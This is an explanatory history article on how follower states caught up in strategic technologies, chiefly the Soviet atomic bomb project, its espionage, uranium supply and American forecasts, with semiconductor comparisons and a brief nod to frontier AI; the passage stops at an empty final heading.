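# Follower states that caught up in strategic technologies, and what their record says about following in AI

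## What does it mean for a state to catch up in a strategic technology?

A strategic technology is one on which a state's military power or economic position substantially depends. Nuclear weapons are the usual military example, and advanced computer chips the usual economic one. One state normally develops the technology first, and the others must then decide whether to pursue it or go without it. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and Japan, then South Korea, took the lead in the world market for memory chips. Other states tried to catch up and stayed behind. Since a state can catch up in one respect and remain far behind in another, comparing these cases requires a few fixed terms.

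### Leaders, followers and lags

The leader is the state that reaches a capability first, and a follower is a state that sets out to reach it afterwards. The lag is the time between when the leader reaches a milestone and when the follower reaches it. The United States was the leader in the atomic bomb and exploded its first device at the Trinity site in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union, a follower, carried out its first test on 29 August 1949, after a lag of four years and six weeks that historians call the atomic monopoly.

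The frontier is the most advanced capability that exists anywhere at a given date. Because it moves, a lag is harder to close than its size at any one date suggests. Jang-Sup Shin (2015), in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, gives the example of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the standard chip for a computer's working memory, which manufacturers sell in generations of rising capacity. As Japanese firms closed in on the 1K chip, which stores about a thousand bits, American firms moved on to the 4K. When the Japanese firms had nearly managed the 4K, the Americans brought out the 16K, so the Japanese firms were still behind even though they had been improving the whole time.

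Parity means having roughly what the leader has, at the same time and in usable quantity. Japan reached it with the 64K chip, which its firms developed in 1979 at nearly the same time as the Americans and went on to mass-produce. Parity in technical skill does not always bring parity in the market, however. In flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off, Toshiba of Japan developed new generations faster in the 2000s, but Samsung of South Korea was quicker to mass-produce them and sold more. Shin therefore measures leadership by market share, which is easier to observe than technical skill.

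### What counts as having the bomb

Catching up is even harder to define for nuclear weapons, because "having the bomb" can refer to quite different achievements. The historian Michael Gordin calls this the problem of specification in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, which examines forecasts of a Soviet bomb that American officials, scientists and journalists made in the late 1940s. Many of them settled on five years, and people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. Most never specified whether they meant the basic information, a working reactor, a production process for the fuel, a first test, a sizable stockpile, or a weapon that could reach the American heartland. Forecasters who agreed on the number therefore disagreed about what would happen in five years.

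A first test is the easiest of these milestones to put a date on, but it may change little by itself. Michael Aaron Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, that a year of operation had given even the United States only enough uranium-235 for the bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. It could not have had another bomb of that type before January 1946. A follower builds a usable stockpile only after its first test, and it takes longer still to match the leader's current arsenal, because the leader keeps building. According to Gordin, the Soviet government kept quiet about its 1949 test partly because it feared the news would provoke an American attack before it had time to build a stockpile.

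The lag also varies with the type of weapon. A chapter by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) lists approximate dates for the states that developed nuclear weapons. The table shows the dates for the first five, with the lag behind the United States calculated from them. The last two columns cover the hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon that uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion.

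| State | Programme began | First atomic test | Lag (years) | First hydrogen-bomb test | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | – | 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 7 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 15 | 1968 | 16 |
| China | c. 1955 | 1964 | 19 | 1967 | 15 |

China tested an atomic bomb four years after France but a hydrogen bomb a year before France, so which of the two was ahead depends on the milestone. Even the single year in the Soviet row depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet device of 1953 had a different design from the American one, and the Soviet Union did not test a two-stage hydrogen bomb, the modern type, until 1955.

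The table also shows that a lag has two parts, the time a follower waits before starting and the time it then takes to catch up. France's fifteen-year lag was made up of ten years before its programme began and five years of work. The starting dates are rough (Soviet physicists were already working on the problem in the middle of the war), but the distinction matters for any state considering following on purpose, because it can choose how long to wait but only partly control how long the work takes.

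### Routes to catching up

A follower can get what it lacks in five main ways, and most followers have combined several of them.

- **Espionage.** Agents obtain documents, samples or descriptions that the owner wants to keep secret. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, passed Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test.
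- **Reverse engineering.** Engineers take an example of a thing apart to work out how to make it, as Soviet engineers did with the American B-29 bomber.
- **Licences and other agreed transfers.** Under a licence the owner of a design or process lets someone else use it, usually for a fee. States also barter. According to CSIS's *Tech-Politik*, a brief that grew out of talks with five historians in 2019 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Germany and the Soviet Union did so between the world wars. German firms got a place to make the weapons that the Versailles treaty forbade them, and the Soviet Union got parts and know-how. Soviet aircraft production went from nothing to supplying the world's largest air force within fifteen years.
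- **Hiring and training.** The follower brings in foreigners who have done the work, or sends its own people to learn from them.
- **Own research.** The follower's scientists and engineers solve the problems themselves, often with the great advantage of knowing that a solution exists.

Among nuclear states, training seems to have mattered more than hiring foreign experts, though hiring gets much of the public attention. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) found that states which built nuclear weapons, or came close, almost never recruited foreigners for significant parts of the work. They typically sent some of their first generation of nuclear scientists to train abroad, often in the name of a civilian energy programme, and then brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. There are exceptions, apparently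 including Iran, which brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach the manufacture of fast detonators, on Dennis's reading of a 2011 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge helps explain why training matters so much. Explicit knowledge is information that can be put into words or symbols, and therefore stored, copied and sent in documents or files. Tacit knowledge is skill that people hold and that documents or drawings do not fully convey. Riding a bicycle is a common example. MacKenzie and Spinardi note in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that most of us can do it, few of us can explain how, and nobody teaches a child to ride with a long list of instructions. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the concept, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell."

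Espionage and reverse engineering mostly yield explicit knowledge or objects, whereas training and hiring can also pass on skill. Carrigan illustrates the difference with Iran's centrifuge programme. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it, and although the Iranians had the materials and plenty of information, many of their machines went out of balance and destroyed themselves. After some time the engineers found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, leaving minute traces of sweat and skin that were enough to unbalance a machine turning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. Fabric gloves solved the problem, but by then Iran had lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks.

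How much tacit knowledge slows followers in general is harder to establish. MacKenzie's evidence includes the second US weapons laboratory, which the government opened at Livermore, California, in 1952. Its staff had full access to Los Alamos's written results but little face-to-face help. Their first two tests, in 1953, failed badly, and one left the tower that held the device standing. The case is only suggestive, because the Livermore designers had chosen to try a new kind of core rather than copy what Los Alamos had done.

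However, the foreign programmes that had tested a bomb by the mid-1990s, when MacKenzie was writing, all seem to have succeeded at the first attempt, which he concedes counts against a strong version of his view on tacit knowledge. He replies that the Soviet and British teams, who both set out to copy an American design, took longer than the Americans had taken to create it. They did, but both countries also had to build an industry to produce the fissile material, with fewer resources than the United States, so missing skill cannot explain all of the extra time. The record best fits Dennis's more modest conclusion that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but does not normally stop it.

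The tacit part of a technology can also change over time. Dennis mentions PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, which at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built the skill into machines that any laboratory can buy. A follower that starts late may therefore be able to buy some of what the leader's people had to learn by practice, though it will still need time to learn to run the equipment.

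### The advantage of coming late

The best-known argument that followers have an advantage comes from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*. He argued that a latecomer does not have to repeat the leader's steps in order, and that its backwardness can send it down a different and sometimes faster path. He therefore thought Karl Marx was only half right that the advanced industrial country shows the less developed one a picture of its own future.

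Nineteenth-century steel shows how starting late can help. The most efficient plant size was growing. Britain had invested early in small works with older methods, and the owners had reason to keep using them. German firms started later and could build the newest and largest plants at once. By the 1890s, according to a historian Shin cites, new British steel plants were a quarter to a third the size of their German competitors. Blast furnaces in southern Russia, a still poorer region, then began to surpass Germany's in equipment. Large plants require capital that poor countries lack, so Gerschenkron expected latecomers to rely on special institutions to raise it and concentrate it on a few industries.

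He did not claim that this works everywhere. He noted that latecomers were slow to master machine tools because making them takes very special skills. The latecomer's advantage is therefore larger when the leader's knowledge is built into equipment that others can buy or build than when it depends on people's skills. Shin adds that the advantage also depends on the leader being stuck with old plant. In semiconductors, a new generation of products arrives every three or four years, and leader and follower alike must replace their facilities. Installing the latest equipment was therefore not enough for the Japanese chipmakers, who had to aim for a generation that did not yet exist.

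### Safe, and wise

If following can work, is it safe? The word covers at least three separate worries.

One danger for a follower is that the leader will coerce or attack it while it is still weak. Before 1949, Soviet officials hinted that the atomic bomb was no longer a secret, and Gordin argues that they did so to deter an American strike. The danger is greatest between the leader's first usable weapons and the follower's, which is one reason the date of a follower's first test is not enough to judge whether it has caught up.

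Haste can also cause accidents. A follower in a hurry may skip checks, and if it works from documents, it may lack the practical experience that, as Carrigan notes, can help a programme through safety problems. Being careful takes time, too. American crews had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground, but the British thought it too dangerous to take off with an assembled bomb and decided to finish assembly in flight. They then feared that this might accidentally start a chain reaction, and in September 1950, two years before the planned date of their first test, they changed the design of the bomb's centre.

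The last worry is that the follower may never close the gap. The frontier may keep moving faster than the follower does, or the leader may use its position to shut others out. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, tried to keep uranium from others. Through the Combined Development Trust, he controlled 97 per cent of the world's known supply. Gordin writes that this hampered the Soviet project considerably, but uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful once people looked for it.

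Reducing one of these dangers can increase another. A crash programme shortens the period in which the leader could attack but makes accidents more likely, while a slow, careful one does the reverse.

Whether following is wise also depends on what a state must give up to do it. The Soviet Union got its bomb quickly, and Gordin attributes much of the speed to Stalin's ability to force the economy towards that one goal at the expense of an impoverished population. Another government might have decided the bomb was not worth that sacrifice, or might have been unable to impose it.

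The question has come back with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, because a state may either try to build such models first or be a fast follower, which lets others go first and plans to match them soon afterwards at lower cost. Gordin compares the old forecasts with present ones about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, where companies hold the secrets and there is no agreed milestone. CSIS's historians, considering the rivalry between the United States and China, warned that no past case is a perfect analogy.

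### Choosing the cases

Past cases also mislead if they are chosen for their fame, because the famous ones are mostly successes. Shin makes this criticism of Gerschenkron, whose theory was based on latecomers that had succeeded and so explains little about those that failed, except that the right institutions did not appear.

Carrigan's finding about training abroad has a similar weakness. She reports such training in almost every successful nuclear state, but her examples include Iraq, which had solved neither fissile material production nor weapon design when it was defeated in the 1991 Gulf War. Training abroad may still be necessary, but it cannot explain why some states succeeded when an unsuccessful state did it too.

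Leadership in memory chips passed from the United States to Japan and then to South Korea. In microprocessors, the chips that do a computer's calculating, Shin found no noticeable change in leadership. Intel created the microprocessor in 1971 and still led more than four decades later, with another American company second. Conclusions about whether a determined follower can overtake the leader in semiconductors therefore depend on which type of chip is studied.

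## How did the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb four years after the United States?

Most of the work of building an atomic bomb is producing several kilograms of uranium-235 or plutonium, metals whose atoms can split in a runaway chain reaction. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium, and separating it from the rest takes huge plants. Plutonium is almost absent from nature, but it forms when uranium is inside a nuclear reactor, and chemists can then extract it. The Soviet Union worked on both metals, as the United States had. It produced plutonium first because its enrichment plants made no highly enriched uranium until 1951, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

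Each stage of making a plutonium bomb uses what the previous stage produced. Miners supply uranium ore, and chemists refine it into very pure metal. Once there is enough metal, physicists can build a small reactor, which proves that the chain reaction works and provides the measurements needed to design a large one. The large reactor makes the plutonium, and a chemical plant extracts it. Only then can weapon designers put a live core into a bomb. A follower can work on several stages at once, but it cannot finish a later one until the earlier ones have supplied what it needs.

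### A laboratory without uranium

Soviet physicists had been thinking about nuclear explosions since 1939, like their colleagues in Britain, Germany and America. In 1941 two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, calculated that about ten kilograms of uranium would be enough for a bomb, close to the 25 pounds (11 kilograms) a British government committee estimated that summer. The German invasion in June kept their paper from being published and stopped most of the research.

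Two things revived Soviet uranium research. The physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics, guessed that the Americans had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942. Meanwhile, Soviet spies had obtained the British committee's report. Reviewing Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books in 1995, Rudolf Peierls, whose calculations had helped start the British project, doubted whether Flerov's letter would have been enough by itself. On 28 September 1942 Stalin ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and to report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. The order, published in the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942), provided for one new laboratory and enough uranium-235 for physics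 experiments.

Igor Kurchatov, who had spent part of the war protecting submarines against magnetic mines, took charge of the new laboratory, which became known as Laboratory No. 2. He accepted reluctantly because he doubted that a bomb could be ready in time to matter against Germany. The kind of reactor he needed uses a moderator, such as heavy water or very pure graphite, to slow down neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms. The Soviet Union had hardly any heavy water, and a graphite reactor needed far more uranium than Kurchatov could get.

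The project stayed small until the end of the war in Europe. Holloway estimates that about a thousand people, possibly fewer, worked on it in early 1945. In May, Kurchatov and Beria, the police chief who had taken charge of it, asked for only 400 more. By then the laboratory had a team of able physicists and a reactor design that Kurchatov had been working on since 1943, but no plutonium and no dependable source of uranium.

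### Beria's committee

The bombing of Hiroshima turned the Soviet laboratory project into an industrial one. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin signed *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945), published by the Wilson Center Digital Archive. It created a Special Committee of nine men under Lavrentiy Beria, whose responsibilities included the secret police and foreign intelligence. Only two members, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, were scientists. Kapitsa wrote to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but could not read the score, and he withdrew from the committee.

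Under the committee, a new First Main Directorate ran the institutes, mines and factories. Boris Vannikov, until then the minister responsible for munitions, headed it. The directorate drew its money from a special line in the state budget and did not have to register its staff with the financial authorities. No other organisation could interfere in its work, or ask for information about it, without permission from the State Defence Committee, which Stalin chaired. The state planning agency set up a separate office to meet the directorate's needs.

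In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. The country had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war, which had also wrecked its western regions. But money and priority could not solve the most urgent problem. In August 1945 nobody in the Soviet government knew where the uranium would come from.

### Finding uranium

Before the war uranium had little use except as a yellow pigment, so geologists had seldom looked for it. Soviet officials knew of some undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and of the old mine at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, which they did not expect to yield much. Groves's Combined Development Trust held nearly all the rest of the known supply, most of it from the Belgian Congo. Donald Steury (2005) notes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the United States had access to ore containing 50 per cent uranium or more, whereas Soviet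 plants often had to use ore with 1 or 2 per cent. Poor ore takes more miners, transport and chemical processing for each ton of metal.

The Soviet Union first eased its uranium shortage with stocks that the Germans had left behind. In May 1945 a Soviet team including the physicists Khariton and Isaak Kikoin searched eastern Germany for the remains of the German nuclear project and found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov later said that this find had saved a year on the first reactor. The Americans removed about a thousand tons of oxide from an area due to become part of the Soviet zone before handing it over.

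A steady supply of uranium came from new mines. In 1946 prospectors found very large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany, in the Erzgebirge mountains between Saxony and Czechoslovakia. The Soviet authorities also opened mines in Central Asia and used prisoners to work them. Most of the ore for the early project came from Eastern Europe. A State Department memorandum of July 1949 estimated that the Soviet Union was obtaining 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, of which 470 to 700 tons came from abroad, almost all from Saxony and Czechoslovakia. By that estimate, about four-fifths of the supply came from territory that the Red Army had reached only in 1945.

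The Soviet Union also needed people who could turn uranium oxide into metal pure enough for a reactor. One of them was Nikolaus Riehl, a German chemist born in St Petersburg, who had made uranium metal for the German project. He helped set up a plant at Elektrostal, east of Moscow, and became the only German to receive the title Hero of Socialist Labour after the 1949 test.

The shortage therefore delayed the project without stopping it, because prospectors found ore in types of rock where nobody had looked before.

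### From the first reactor to the test

Kurchatov took personal charge of the experimental uranium-graphite reactor, which started working in Moscow on 25 December 1946. Beria came to watch and was unimpressed, asking whether that was all and how he could be sure the reactor was running. It was far too small to produce enough material for a bomb, but it showed that Soviet uranium and graphite were pure enough to sustain a chain reaction, and Kurchatov could use it to test materials for a bigger reactor.

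Work on the weapon was already under way. In 1946 the government founded a design bureau at Sarov, some 400 kilometres east of Moscow, with Khariton as its chief scientist. *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, ordered the bureau to have a plutonium bomb ready to test by 1 January 1948 and a uranium bomb by 1 June 1948. The resolution called the bombs "jet engines" to disguise them. The bureau also had to finish five prototypes of each, without their nuclear fuel, by 1 September 1947, so the designers could develop the explosives, the detonators and the casing while they waited for plutonium. To save time, Khariton and Kurchatov chose to copy the American plutonium design, which they knew from espionage. Khariton's group still had to check everything, because it could not be certain that the information was reliable.

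The designers then had to wait for the plutonium plant, which the government built near Chelyabinsk in the Urals. Prisoners put up the reactor building. The reactor started in June 1948, and a chemical plant nearby was ready to extract plutonium from the reactor's used uranium. Holloway recalled in his interview that technical problems forced the operators to shut the reactor down for a year. The shutdown was probably shorter, since the test took place only about fourteen months after the reactor started.

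On 29 August 1949 the bomb exploded near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, with a force equal to about 20,000 tons of TNT. Beria drove straight from the command bunker to Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist who had officially observed the American tests in the Pacific in 1946, and asked him whether the explosion had looked like the American ones.

The project was late by the Soviet government's own schedule. Kurchatov had at first promised a bomb in 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that this was impossible. The first test came almost twenty months after the deadline in the 1946 resolution.

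### How the intervals compare

The United States took 957 days to go from its first reactor to its first bomb test, and the Soviet Union took 978. The table gives these dates and those of the first large reactor each country built to make plutonium for bombs. The American one was at Hanford in Washington state.

| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reactor | 2 December 1942 | 25 December 1946 | 4 years 3 weeks |
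| First large plutonium reactor | September 1944 | June 1948 | about 3 years 9 months |
| First test | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 | 4 years 6 weeks |

The Soviet Union was four years behind the United States when its first reactor started, and still four years behind when it tested a bomb. The delay built up before then, first during the war, when the project had few people and little uranium, and then in the sixteen months after Hiroshima, when Kurchatov was gathering materials for the reactor. Soviet engineers later gained some time and then lost it. They took about 18 months to get from the small reactor to the large one, compared with 22 for the Americans, but about 14 months to get from the large reactor to a test, compared with 10. A stoppage at the Chelyabinsk reactor would help explain the slower finish.

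Knowing that a bomb would work, and having a description of one, may have helped the Soviet Union even though the two intervals are similar. Soviet builders also had a ruined economy, a smaller industrial base and poorer ore, and these handicaps may have cancelled out the advantages. Two cases are too few to establish that the work takes about two and a half years whoever does it, although Gordin points out that no later nuclear state has built a bomb faster than the Americans did.

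The United States also did more work in the same time. By July 1945 it had built a second industry to produce uranium-235, and within four weeks of its first test it had dropped two bombs on Japan. According to William Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the Soviet test for the National Security Archive, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not start producing them in quantity until 1953.

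Comparisons of whole projects are less reliable, because they depend on when each project is said to have begun. Peierls counted four years from Stalin's crash programme to the test and thought the Manhattan Project had taken about as long. Gordin puts the American project at three and a half years. Counted from Stalin's order of September 1942, the Soviet project lasted almost seven years, though for the first three it was little more than a laboratory. The time from reactor start-up to bomb test is a fairer measure of how quickly each country could do the same work, because both events have definite dates.

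### The workforce and the money

Official Soviet figures for 1951, which Holloway cites, show more than 600,000 people involved in the atomic project. About half were looking for uranium or mining it. About 200,000 were mining in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 were prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 people worked in construction, and only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants, the plutonium centre and similar facilities. Uranium supply, by contrast, had never been a huge problem for the Manhattan Project, Holloway says.

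These figures date from two years after the first test, when the government was expanding the industry, so they overstate the number of people it took to make the first bomb. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) reports a 1950 CIA estimate of up to 460,000 people. The two numbers may not count the same jobs, but both imply a workforce several hundred times the size of Kurchatov's at the start of 1945.

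Holloway's breakdown does not separate prisoners from free workers, and the number of prisoners is the least certain part of the record, but they are known to have mined uranium in Central Asia and built the plutonium reactor. The 1946 resolution also put the Interior Ministry, which ran the labour camps, in charge of building the design bureau at Sarov. Holloway, quoted by Peierls, writes that very few of the prisoners in the mines were freed even after completing their sentences, presumably because they knew too much.

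The cost in money is even harder to establish. The 1946 resolution set aside 30 million roubles for the first phase of construction at Sarov, one of many sites. It also allowed the Interior Ministry to build there without an approved design or cost estimate and to claim back whatever it spent. The central directorate's spending fell under a special heading outside the ordinary controls. Even a complete total in roubles would mean little, since the state set the prices and paid prisoners next to nothing.

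The project also needed scarce resources. The same resolution doubled the pay of some staff at Sarov, promised the scientists and managers three meals a day, and allotted the site more than a kilometre of carpet and a thousand metres of silk, when most Soviet citizens were short of food and clothing. According to Gordin, factories that the Soviet government took from Central and Eastern Europe supplied part of the chemical industry that the project needed.

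### Radiation at the plutonium plant

The plant in the Urals harmed its workers and its neighbours. By the figures usually cited, staff at the reactor and the chemical plant received an average dose of around 100 rem a year in the worst of the early years, compared with an annual limit of 5 rem for American radiation workers today. From 1949 the plant also emptied liquid radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river that supplied villages downstream with drinking water. The usual estimate is that it had released about 2.75 million curies by 1956, most of it in 1950 and 1951.

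Haste was only one cause of the harm. Any plutonium plant of that period would have produced dangerous waste, and doctors knew less than they do now about the long-term effects of moderate doses. But the managers could have built waste storage before starting the plant, or taken workers off the job after a high dose, though either would have slowed the work. Beria had a representative in each nuclear plant to watch the directors, who had good reason to fear a missed deadline more than an accident. In the 1990s, when former participants could speak openly, Holloway noted in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that there was great concern in Russia about the project's effects on health, its pollution and the risk of further accidents.

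### What the Americans expected

American officials expected the Soviet bomb later than it came. Most of the forecasts in the table are ones that Gordin collected.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Time to a Soviet bomb | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 5 years with a major effort, 7 to 10 at a peacetime pace | 1950 to 1955 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 |
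| General Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the work was completely secret | 1960 to 1965 |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | perhaps 2 years | 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | at least 4 years, perhaps more than 20 | 1952 or later |
| CIA | July 1948 | 2 years at the earliest, probably 5 | mid-1950 to mid-1953 |

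Only Vandenberg's guess was too early, and he soon raised it to five years. Bethe and Seitz came within about two years by considering what a country would need: a motive, scientists, industry, a starting point and uranium.

Gordin notes that forecasters with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates and to miss by more. Groves knew better than anyone how hard the factories had been to build, and he knew, as most other forecasters did not, that his side controlled almost all the known uranium. Secrecy also meant that nobody could put all the evidence together, and agencies filled the gaps with assumptions that suited them. The Air Force, which would deliver American atomic bombs, expected a Soviet one soon, and the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, expected it much later.

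Gordin argues that Groves correctly identified uranium, heavy industry and civilian needs as the main obstacles to the Soviet project, but judged them by what an economy could do in normal circumstances, without allowing for Stalin. In Gordin's account, the physicists made closer estimates because they concentrated on the physics, the one part of the work that terror could not speed up. Groves's testimony supports this reading. He estimated that a major effort would take five years from September 1945, which was only about a year too long if he meant the scientific and industrial work to overlap. He went wrong by giving more weight to the slower cases.

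The CIA's analysts made a smaller error. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and over the next two years they settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date. Steury notes that their projections became more precise but less accurate. They relied on pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little uranium to move quickly.

American analysts had evidence that their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves was too low. In December 1946 an engineer from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone, told the Americans that the plant was producing 500 kilograms a day of very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal from its ore. Henry Lowenhaupt's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* says American nuclear intelligence had been waiting for such a lead. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, enough to make up to 60 tons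 of uranium metal, while total American calcium production was 3 to 5 tons a year. The analysts noticed that a project of that size did not fit their estimate of Soviet reserves, but they kept the estimate.

In their report of 1 June 1947, the analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had at most a small pilot reactor, like the American one of December 1942. They concluded that if Soviet scientists then advanced as fast as the Americans had, the Soviet Union could not have a bomb before January 1950. The American interval of 957 days from reactor to bomb test was a good guide, although Steury argues that American experience did not offer a valid timetable for the Soviet project. Counted from the actual start of the Soviet reactor, on 25 December 1946, it gives 8 August 1949, three weeks before the Soviet test. The analysts put the starting date five months too late, and they treated as a worst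 case a pace that turned out to be close to normal.

American officials were also watching for the wrong kind of reactor. A State Department memorandum of July 1949 cited definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, and reported not even low-grade rumours of graphite suitable for a reactor. It did not rule out a graphite reactor, but one had already been running in the Urals for a year.

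On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet test, and scientists spent the next weeks confirming what it was. On 20 September, three days before President Truman announced the test, CIA analysts issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told a congressional committee in October that the agency had been only a few months out. He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date the agency had considered possible. Its most probable date was wrong by nearly four years.

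## How much time did spying save the Soviet bomb project?

Historians commonly estimate that espionage brought the first Soviet test forward by one to two years. Nobody can measure the saving, because there was no Soviet bomb project without spies to compare against. Any estimate has to be based on what the spies supplied and whether it sped up the work that was holding the project back.

### Who passed what

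Historians have identified four Soviet spies at Los Alamos. The most valuable, Klaus Fuchs, was a German communist who had fled to Britain, joined the British bomb project and moved to Los Alamos with a British team in 1944. He had earlier worked on the theory of the uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, according to Alan Carr's *Oscar Seborer* (2020), a history written at Los Alamos. Fuchs therefore knew about both the production of bomb material and the design of the weapon, as almost no other senior researcher did.

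Fuchs's reports on plutonium mattered most. The simplest atomic bomb, the gun type, fires one piece of nuclear material into another. Los Alamos had planned to use it for both uranium and plutonium, but found in 1944 that the design would not work with plutonium. The laboratory turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the problem with plutonium was completely new to the Soviet physicists, who had no samples of the metal to test. Fuchs handed over the description of the bomb in June 1945. In September he also reported how much uranium-235 and plutonium the Americans were producing, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*.

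Theodore Hall, a physicist who had graduated from Harvard at 18, offered his services to a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. He supplied a second account of the implosion design and information on separating uranium. Pruitt reports in a History.com article that David Greenglass, an army machinist, passed on a hand-drawn sketch of the implosion bomb with notes. Greenglass knew the shapes of the explosive charges because his group made them.

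The fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, was unknown to the public until Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, identified him from FBI files. He was an army technician with some training in electrical engineering. A lawyer who had served as the go-between told a friend, who was secretly an FBI informant, in writing that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". The New York Times then suggested that Seborer probably knew more than the other three. Carr instead rates his information as about equal in value to Greenglass's, because Seborer's group worked on the circuits that fired the detonators and the laboratory's rules confined technicians to what their jobs required. Nobody has found a record of what Seborer passed on, and Carr's estimate, which rests on Seborer's duties, is more reliable than the claim of a lawyer who was in no position to judge the information's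 importance.

Spies elsewhere supplied plans of the Oak Ridge plant, data on a Canadian reactor and a tiny sample of uranium-235. They passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material in all, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that reviews the historians' work. The American government also published a good deal itself in the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project that came out days after Hiroshima. Soviet engineers used it as a general guide and a checklist of problems. It contained much about uranium but, as Dennis notes, little about the plutonium bomb. The Soviet project would have had the Smyth Report even without spies, so the implosion design is the clearest case of something only espionage could supply.

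### How Kurchatov used the reports

Soviet leaders were slow to act on the first reports. The British committee's finding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, when the German army was approaching the city and a weapon that would take years to build was no help. Beria also suspected a trap because the material from his agents in Britain was so good. Kurchatov did not see the report until about a year later. He judged that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than his colleagues had thought.

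Kurchatov used the reports to decide which lines of research to follow and which to drop. He wrote to Mikhail Pervukhin, a senior official, that intelligence allowed his laboratory to bypass "many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem", a remark that Carnegie Quarterly quotes from Holloway's book. He could not tell most of his colleagues where the ideas came from, so he presented them in seminars as his own, and his colleagues credited him with remarkable intuition. The physicists then did the research independently, and Kurchatov could check their results against the American ones.

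This procedure kept the source secret, but it reduced the time the stolen information might have saved, because physicists who did not know an answer existed had to work it out in full. The reports might also have been mistaken, or planted by the FBI, though two descriptions of the bomb from separate spies made both less likely.

### Why they copied the American bomb

By the time of the first Soviet test, Khariton's designers had their own bomb design on paper, which was lighter than the American one and was expected to produce a bigger explosion. They still built a copy of the American plutonium bomb first. When they tested their own design on 24 September 1951, it was nearly twice as powerful as the copy.

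Stalin wanted the project to follow the American path because he thought it was the fastest and most reliable. The designers also had personal reasons to avoid a failure. Soviet scientists later told a story that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case the test failed, and that after it succeeded he crossed out "execution" and wrote in the title Hero of Socialist Labour. Holloway does not believe the list existed, but he thinks the story shows how the scientists saw their position.

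Kapitsa, who had already quarrelled with Beria, seems to have complained to Stalin that the project was slavishly following Western ideas when it could have developed Soviet ones. The 1951 test suggests he was right about the designers' ability, but it does not show that they could have had their own bomb ready in 1949.

### What historians and participants estimate

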